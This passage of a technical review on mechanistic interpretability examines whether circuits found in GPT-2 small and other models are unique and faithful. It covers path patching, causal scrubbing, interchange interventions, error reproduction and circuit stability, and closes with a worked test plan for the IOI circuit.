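The search gives each edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns this into a value between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

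$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{size}} + \beta\, L_{\text{rest}} + \frac{\gamma}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the terms. The first three terms reward a circuit that performs the task, has few edges and leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The last term, which is new, penalises edges in $R$, the circuit from an earlier search, and so pushes the next search towards different edges.

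For IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the model's edges. Both chose the correct name over the wrong one every time, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. That is about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random circuits of these sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. On a Python task and several grammar tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11% and were at least 91% accurate.

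Even without the penalty, changing only the random seed gave IOI circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. Other search methods were also unstable. For example, ACDC found different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the arbitrary order in which it examined the heads of a layer.

Much of this variety depends on what the circuits are required to preserve. Chen and colleagues ran another method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. When the circuits had to match the model's full output distribution, 226 of the 787 edges found in any IOI circuit appeared in all of them. When the circuits only had to get the task right, 35 of 644 did. Accuracy was at least 97% with both objectives. More circuits can choose the right name than can also reproduce the rest of the model's output distribution.

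The circuits share more components than edges. The two IOI circuits each use about 70% of the model's components, and their component overlap is 64%. Random selections of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%, so this is only modest evidence that both circuits rely on the same components.

### Separate circuits or a shared core

Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are not backups, because they are present and active in the undamaged model. They conclude that researchers should regard a discovered circuit as one of many valid realisations of a task rather than as *the* mechanism for it. The overlap figures support the claim that there are many valid realisations, but it is much less certain that the circuits are separate mechanisms.

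When Chen and colleagues deleted the edges of one of the two IOI circuits (A) from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing. The damaged model still contained 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the other circuit (B), which can do the task perfectly alone. If B worked independently of A, the model should have kept most of its ability to do the task. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to B, or B works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Either way, the two circuits are less independent than their low overlap suggests.

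The edges common to many circuits also seem important. Across 20 searches with the overlap penalty, 11 edges appeared in every IOI circuit, and these alone gave more than 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues emphasise that 11 is small compared with the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, but it is more than chance would produce. If each search had picked 3% of the edges at random, the chance that a particular edge would appear in all 20 circuits would be $0.03^{20}$, so we would expect no common edges.

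Chen and colleagues reduced this core to three edges that still gave 86.7% accuracy. They lead from the embedding to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Deleting any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%, worse than guessing. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple chain, where cutting one edge should do as much damage as cutting two. They also suggest that the ability depends heavily on a very small part of the model, which is evidence for localisation.

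When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges, their search found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded when they split the prompts by name order and searched for a separate circuit for each order. They infer that the core seems indispensable only because IOI combines two tasks. But splitting the prompts also makes the problem easier. If the correct name always comes first, a circuit can copy the first name without detecting which name occurs twice. The new circuits may therefore have skipped the step that requires the core.

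Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that low-overlap circuits should be common. There are so many possible circuits that some must have nearly the same effect on the logits. Two circuits with $s$ of the model's $E$ edges must nearly agree if

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D},$$

where $B$ is the largest effect of one edge on any logit, $\delta$ is the allowed difference and $D$ is the number of logits to match over all prompts. The proof counts one edge per head or MLP, so $E$ is 156 for GPT-2 small and there are at most $2^{156}$ circuits. The right-hand side is at least $2^{D}$. The guarantee therefore disappears once there are 156 logits to match, or 78 prompts with two names each. The argument also establishes only that two circuits agree with each other, and the theorem assumes that they agree with the full model as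 well. The case for many valid circuits in GPT-2 small therefore depends on the experiments.

### Whether equivalent circuits share an algorithm

A defender of pipeline explanations can reply that different circuits may carry out the same algorithm, much as two copies of a program can use different memory locations. The interchangeable circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues report for words of different frequency may be an example. If so, a pipeline claim about roles and intermediate results could be true even though more than one set of edges can implement it.

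The reply works well for backup name movers. "Heads at the end of the prompt attend to the remaining name and copy it" can describe the model both intact and without its three main name movers, whereas a diagram that names only those three heads describes only the intact model. The broader claim also implies a prediction that could fail. If the backups do the same job in the same pipeline, they should follow the S-inhibition signal, so redirecting that signal after removing the main name movers should make the backups copy the wrong name.

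The reply may be false for the three-edge circuit. Gong and colleagues identify head 10.7 as a negative name mover, so it should lower the scores of names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives nothing through its queries and keys, so it should attend about equally to every position. "John" occurs twice in an IOI prompt and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's score more. The circuit could then produce the right name just because "John" occurs more often, without S-inhibition or name-mover heads.

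This explanation is inferred from the wiring, but Nainani and colleagues' TripleIO prompts would test it. The full model still ranks Mary above John when Mary's name appears three times and John's twice, while a circuit that counts names should rank John higher. If the circuit does rank John higher, then it and the model give the same answers on ordinary IOI prompts but use different algorithms.

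The reply that these circuits share an algorithm is untestable if the algorithm is described too generally. Every successful IOI circuit "outputs the name that occurs once" because the task requires it, so calling this a shared algorithm only means that all the circuits get the answer right. The claim is testable only if it specifies intermediate results that another correct method might not compute.

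Even then, the claim can become too easy to satisfy if researchers choose which activations represent each intermediate result after seeing the data. In the XOR network, for example, two algorithms with different intermediate results both passed every intervention test. No new input can distinguish them, because they give the same answer on all four possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and give causal reasons for anything it leaves out. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough, because two very different explanations may differ in size by only one node.

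They also point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary to predict or control a model. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different quantities but make the same predictions. For control, however, it matters that explanations that agree about the intact model can differ about what happens when components are removed. If someone removed GPT-2 small's three name movers to stop it from completing IOI sentences, it would still strongly prefer the correct name.

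## Tests of compositional claims

A high faithfulness score doesn't establish that the arrows in a circuit diagram are right, that each part does what its label describes, or that the circuit also explains the model's mistakes. Researchers have proposed separate tests for each claim, and several well-known circuits do badly on these tests.

### Path patching and the wiring

In its simplest form, path patching changes what one head receives from another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to claims about any set of paths from input to output. The procedure has four steps:

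1. Redraw the model so that every path starts from its own copy of the prompt. If two later components read the same head, each gets a separate copy of that head and of everything before it.
2. Choose a reference prompt $x_r$ and a counterfactual prompt $x_c$.
3. Feed $x_r$ into the paths that the explanation counts as important and $x_c$ into all the others.
4. Compare the output with the model's normal output on $x_r$. If the other paths really are unimportant, nothing should change.

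If $G$ is the model, $G_H$ the patched version and $\delta$ a measure of the difference between two outputs, the proportion explained is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\delta(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c))]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\delta(G(x_r),\, G(x_c))]}.$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to the standard account of induction in a two-layer, attention-only model. In that account, the induction head takes its query and value straight from the token embeddings and its keys from the previous-token head. They measured the loss on ordinary web text and set 0% at the score for claiming that the induction heads don't matter at all. They then added paths in three rounds:

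| Paths counted as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| Also what other first-layer heads write about the same token | 48.6% |
| Also matches on the last three tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Also a tendency to repeat certain earlier words in any context | 73.5% |

The best-known pipeline therefore explained less than a third of what these heads do for the model. Part of the shortfall comes from testing on ordinary text, where one of the two heads also did the "parroting" in the last row. The standard account may describe induction well but the induction heads poorly.

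Path patching tests whether the chosen paths are sufficient, so an incomplete explanation can still get a high score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. If there are five components, any three determine the result, so an explanation that lists only three gets a perfect score. The test also doesn't check what information travels along a path.

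### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan and colleagues (2022), does check some of that information. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph of intermediate results and assigns each result to a part of the model. Suppose the input is three numbers, and the explanation is that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), A should reach the same result, so swapping A's activation between them should do no harm. The algorithm makes every swap of this kind at once:

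1. Pick a reference prompt and start at the output.
2. For each part that the explanation connects to the output, pick another random prompt on which that part's intermediate result would be the same.
3. For every other input to the output, use an activation from an unrelated random prompt.
4. Treat each part from step 2 in the same way, working backwards until reaching the tokens.
5. Run the model on this mixture and measure how much of its performance remains.

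The test covers wiring and, to some extent, roles. If the S-inhibition heads send only the position of the repeated name, their outputs should be interchangeable between all prompts that share that position, whatever the names are.

Redwood Research first used causal scrubbing on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. One claim was that three heads pass the important information to the output: two check that the string starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Testing this claim together with an account of how the first two heads work preserved 88% of the model's performance. Replacing that account with one of the third head preserved 84%, and including both preserved 72%. Scores tend to fall as an explanation becomes more specific, because it allows more activations to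 be swapped between inputs. The test with both accounts combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run.

On text chosen so that induction was likely to help, the simple account of induction recovered 35% of performance and a refined one recovered 86%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made similar refinements, which is reassuring, although both teams worked at Redwood Research.

Causal scrubbing can also accept false explanations. If two properties always occur together in the data, swapping activations between inputs that share one preserves the other, so a detector for the first can pass as a detector for the second. An explanation can score too well if it leaves out components that work against the answer, such as negative name movers, because scrubbing disrupts their opposing effect. The method also requires a lot of compute because, as Conmy and colleagues point out, the number of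 paths grows exponentially and each one needs part of a forward pass.

There is also no agreed score that an explanation must reach to pass. In a later comment on the post, a team member described the team's results on IOI as "mediocre" and credited causal scrubbing with persuading them to stop interpretability research. In another comment, the team admitted that it did not know what a score such as 50% means, and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. Others in the discussion reported that explanations of toy models, including one for modular addition, held up well, so the low scores elsewhere are probably due more to incomplete explanations than to an impossible test.

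### Interchange interventions and the algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should not change the answer. Interchange interventions, like those on the XOR network, are a stronger test of an algorithm because they change an intermediate result and check whether the network gives the new answer that the algorithm would. They are the main test in causal abstraction, a theory Geiger and colleagues developed to define when an algorithm is a correct simplified description of a network.

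Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes $a + b$ and then adds $c$. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation that supposedly stores $a + b$ with its value from a run on (4, 5, 7). If the proposal is right, the answer should be $9 + 3 = 12$. If the activation stores $b + c$ instead, the answer should be $1 + 12 = 13$, and if it plays no part, the answer should still be 6. All three possibilities give the same answer on an undisturbed run, so only the intervention can tell them apart, which makes it the natural test of components' roles and the sequence of intermediate results.

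*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of the formal tests and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. The two are closely related, however. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes causal scrubbing as a set of interchange interventions on every connection in the network, restricted to swaps that keep the intermediate results unchanged.

It is difficult to decide which activations correspond to which intermediate result. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a researcher who tests the wrong correspondences may miss existing structure. One response is to search for a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Sutter and colleagues (2025) object that if this map can be any nonlinear function, passing the test provides almost no evidence that the model implements the algorithm.

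Suppose every prompt produces a different activation in some layer. A sufficiently flexible map can identify the prompt from its activation and calculate the algorithm's intermediate result itself. After the swap, it can supply whichever activation makes the later layers produce the predicted answer. The network would then appear to implement almost any algorithm, including ones it doesn't use.

Allowing only linear maps makes this much harder, but a test may then fail only because the network stores the result in a nonlinear form. Swapping the whole output of a named head requires no map, which is a good reason to test claims about heads directly where possible, even though a whole head may carry several results at once.

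### Which published circuits pass

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested circuits as wholes. They wrote three properties of an ideal circuit as statistical hypotheses:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: after removing the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
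- Minimality: every edge should matter. To judge this, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from one of them. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than that.

They applied these tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four found in trained transformers. The "docstring" circuit comes from a four-layer model that fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions.

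| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two most studied circuits in GPT-2 small fail all of these tests, but the tests are demanding. A circuit that scores very slightly below the model on every prompt fails the equivalence test, even if the difference has no practical importance. Yet a circuit passes if it scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half. Passing means only that the data did not rule out the ideal, so it is easier to pass with fewer examples.

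Shi and colleagues also compared the published circuits with random ones and found them far from random. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the published circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model. The circuits therefore capture something real, but they include some unnecessary edges and omit parts that matter. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly concludes that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

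### Scores that depend on the ablation

The same circuit can score well or poorly on faithfulness depending on how it is tested. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in designing a faithfulness test: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement values, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made all six choices the same way.

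Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in terms of edges but evaluated it by ablating whole heads. Restoring clean activations in the circuit also differs from corrupting everything outside it. Restored activations can still affect the output through edges outside the circuit, whereas corrupting everything else confines information from the clean prompt to the circuit.

Scores from Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, show how much the replacement values alone can matter. They tested four IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, replacing what lay outside each circuit with averages, with activations from a prompt containing three different names, or with constants trained to make the circuit match the model as closely as possible. A score of 1 is a perfect match on average:

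| IOI circuit | Averages | Another prompt | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuits look the worst of the four when ablated activations are replaced with averages, but almost perfect when they are replaced with activations from another prompt. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation helps define the task the circuit has to perform. A score such as "87% faithful" is therefore incomplete without the six choices behind it, and comparing scores from two papers is usually pointless.

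### Prompts on which circuits fail

Averages hide individual failures whichever ablation a study uses. Suppose a circuit's logit difference is wrong by 0.1 on 990 prompts and by 5 on the other ten. The average error is only about 0.15, although the circuit misdescribes the model on those ten prompts. Zhang and colleagues cite *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) as evidence that average scores can miss substantial disagreements between a circuit and the model. In an adversarial test, researchers search for the inputs on which the two differ most. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest reporting the largest unexplained effect instead of the average when rare failures matter.

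The prompts that the model gets wrong are an obvious place to look. A circuit is supposed to explain what the model does, so it should make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the circuit's answer matched the model's, separately for prompts that the model answered correctly and incorrectly:

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M \neq y),$$

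where $\hat y_C$ and $\hat y_M$ are the answers of the circuit and the model and $y$ is the correct one. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that was always right would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of all prompts without reproducing a single error.

The IOI circuits they tested come fairly close to this. With averages as replacement values, the four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it got right but only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors, even though its faithfulness score was 0.956. Three of the circuits came from searches designed to match the model's full output distribution, so rewarding correct answers during the search does not fully explain the low agreement on errors.

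Errors may be harder to reproduce only because the model narrowly favours its answer on those prompts, so a small disturbance can change it. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model gave by equally small margins. The manual IOI circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. On multiple-choice science questions the gap often shrank, and in one setting for Llama-3.1-8B the circuit reproduced errors better than the matched correct answers (54.9% against 46.7%). The docstring circuit found by EAP-IG reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers. Circuits therefore often fail to reproduce errors, but not always, and the IOI circuit is an especially bad case.

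### What the IOI circuit leaves out

To find the missing parts, Zhang and colleagues started with the 26 heads and restored the outputs of omitted heads at particular token positions, choosing additions that recovered errors without losing many correct answers. Their final extension added 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, it gave these results:

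| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Extended | 75.1% | 98.93% |
| Original, biased towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.93% |
| Random extensions of similar structure | 17.3 to 41.3% | Not compared |

The biased circuit shows that the extension doesn't succeed just by choosing the wrong name more often. The random extensions show that restoring more of the model explains some of the improvement, but not most of it. Error reproduction rose by less, from 40.9% to 60.9%, when the replacement activations came from other prompts.

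Zhang and colleagues traced how the extension reproduced 137 more errors than the original circuit. They took the change in the S-inhibition heads' output that came from the second mention of the subject, and patched only that into the queries of the original circuit's name movers, including the negative and backup ones. The original circuit then gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The connection between S-inhibition heads and name movers therefore carries mistakes as well as correct answers.

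This is strong evidence for the wiring, but it complicates the role. If the signal contained only the position of the repeated name, the object John gives away should not affect it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information from "snack", so that those heads processed "gave a bone to" as if it were "gave a snack to". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors. When they held the S-inhibition outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects the signal, though they couldn't tell which property of the word was responsible.

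A second route to the errors runs through the name movers' keys. Five first-layer heads help form the representation of the correct name, and restoring their influence on those keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Some errors can evidently arise through either route.

Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test, and a circuit could match the model's wrong answers through a different mechanism. Their results show that the original account of GPT-2 small leaves out influences on the name movers that decide the answer when the model fails. They don't refute its explanation of how the model gets more than 99% of these prompts right.

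### Circuit stability and generalisation

The tests so far examine one circuit on one set of prompts. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares a model's circuits for different parts of the same task. Sun avoids deciding which edges belong to a circuit by giving every edge a score, which makes a "soft circuit". The score of edge $e$ is the average change in a performance measure $L$ after ablating it:

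$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\,],$$

where $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without that edge. Next, the researcher divides the task into subtasks $s$, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and finds a soft circuit $c_s$ for each. The similarity $K$ of two soft circuits is the rank correlation of their edge scores. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if

$$\inf_{\mathcal S}\; \mathbb{E}_{s, s' \sim \mathcal S}\,[K(c_s, c_{s'})] > \varepsilon .$$

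The average similarity between subtasks, weighted towards common subtasks, must exceed $\varepsilon$ for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers. Li and Subramani's measure of consistency instead compares individual examples and counts only the components included in a circuit.

Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, giving 64 subtasks. At a correlation threshold of 0.4, all 64 were linked in a single group. At 0.6, they split into roughly five groups, including one where the first number was longer and another where the second was longer. Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model with a general procedure should do equally well on both. Gemma did better when the longer number came first, and reversing the order sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%.

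Sun infers that the model has not fully learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, and suggests a possible causal link between unstable circuits and failures to generalise. The accuracy gap supports the inference without any circuit analysis. The causal link is less certain, because a model that reads from left to right could use different edges for 12345 + 67 and 67 + 12345 and still get both right. A correlation of 0.6 is also hard to judge without knowing how similar two soft circuits for the same subtask would be if they came from different sets of examples. Sun also reports that stability predicts generalisation on Boolean expressions and sports questions, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to addition.

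*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library, CircuitKIT, that combines stability across new samples with five other checks. Two measure faithfulness in different ways, and the others cover changes to the prompts, comparison with random circuits, and transfer to a related task. The transfer score divides a circuit's faithfulness on the new task by its faithfulness on the original one. A high score can be misleading, as with the built-in pair of IOI and DoubleIO. On Nainani and colleagues' figures, the original IOI circuit would score about 1.4 on this pair because of S2 Hacking, not because it generalises well.

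### A worked test plan: "S-inhibition heads feed name movers"

The following plan illustrates how a researcher could combine these tests for one link in the IOI circuit. Its thresholds are arbitrary, but the researcher should fix some thresholds before running it. The claim is that in GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) send the position of the repeated name to the queries of the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which makes the name movers attend to the other name.

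The main experiment patches the S-inhibition signal from one prompt into another. The source prompt is "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which repeats the first name. The target prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which repeats the second name. The model should answer "John" if the signal means "ignore the first name", but the patch should have little effect if the signal means "ignore Tom", because Tom isn't in the target prompt.

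| Part of the claim | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | With the signal from the Tom prompt, the name movers attend to "John" and the model answers "John" | The answer stays "Mary", or changes only when both prompts contain the same names |
| Wiring | Sending the signal only to the name movers' queries has at least half the effect of sending it everywhere | It has no more effect than the same patch from four other heads in layers 7 and 8 |
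| Order | With the S-inhibition outputs held fixed, corrupting the duplicate-token and induction heads barely changes where the name movers attend | Their attention changes almost as much as it does without holding anything fixed |
| Unseen templates | The same heads give the same results on every new template that the model can solve | On some of these templates, the patch has no more effect than one from the four comparison heads |
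| Second model | Heads that attend to the repeated name control where the name-copying heads attend | The model solves the task and has both kinds of head, but patching the first kind doesn't affect the second |

The role test is an interchange intervention, because it predicts a particular new answer. If the signal transfers between prompts about drinks but not between a prompt about a drink and one about a bone, it carries more than a position, as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest.

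The wiring test applies path patching to one set of edges. The researcher must decide in advance whether "name movers" includes the eight backups and the two negative name movers, since all of them may receive the same signal. Patching only the three main name movers could show a small effect because the others still respond to the original signal, which would not refute a claim about the whole group.

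The layer numbers are not evidence for the claimed order of the steps, because heads in layers 7 and 8 always run before heads in layers 9 and 10. An experiment can test whether the result of the earlier steps has to pass through the S-inhibition heads. Holding those heads' outputs fixed blocks that route, so any remaining effect on the name movers must have travelled another way.

New templates should differ from the original 15 in more than their nouns, for example by placing a clause between the names or changing the verb. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a circuit as including transfer to held-out examples, patching that restores the behaviour, ablation that destroys it and a simpler replacement that preserves it. The number of templates matters more than the number of names in each. If the claim fails on a fraction $p$ of all wordings, the chance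 that $n$ randomly chosen templates all pass is $(1-p)^n$. If ten templates all pass, the claim could still fail on up to 26% of wordings, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit below 10% requires 29 templates that all pass.

The researcher should run these tests in the full model, because an isolated circuit can get the right answer through S2 Hacking. The tests should also include prompts that the model gets wrong. If the claim holds, replacing the signal in those prompts with one from a matching prompt that the model gets right should correct many of the answers. A failure on one template would refute the claim for that wording but would not invalidate the result on the original prompts.

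Testing the claim in a second model requires a way to find the heads. If the researcher defines S-inhibition heads as those that change the name movers' queries, a test of whether the two are connected cannot fail. It would be fairer to select S-inhibition heads by whether they attend from the end of the sentence to the second mention of the subject, select name movers by what their weights copy, and only then test the connection. The heads must match the originals in function and relations, two of Trott's axes, but can be in different layers. A model from the Qwen or Llama family would be a stronger test than Pythia, where Tigges and colleagues have already found this stage. If both kinds of head exist but are not connected, that would be clear evidence against the claim. Finding only one kind would be harder to interpret, because the model might perform the missing function differently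 or spread it over heads too weak to pass the selection test.
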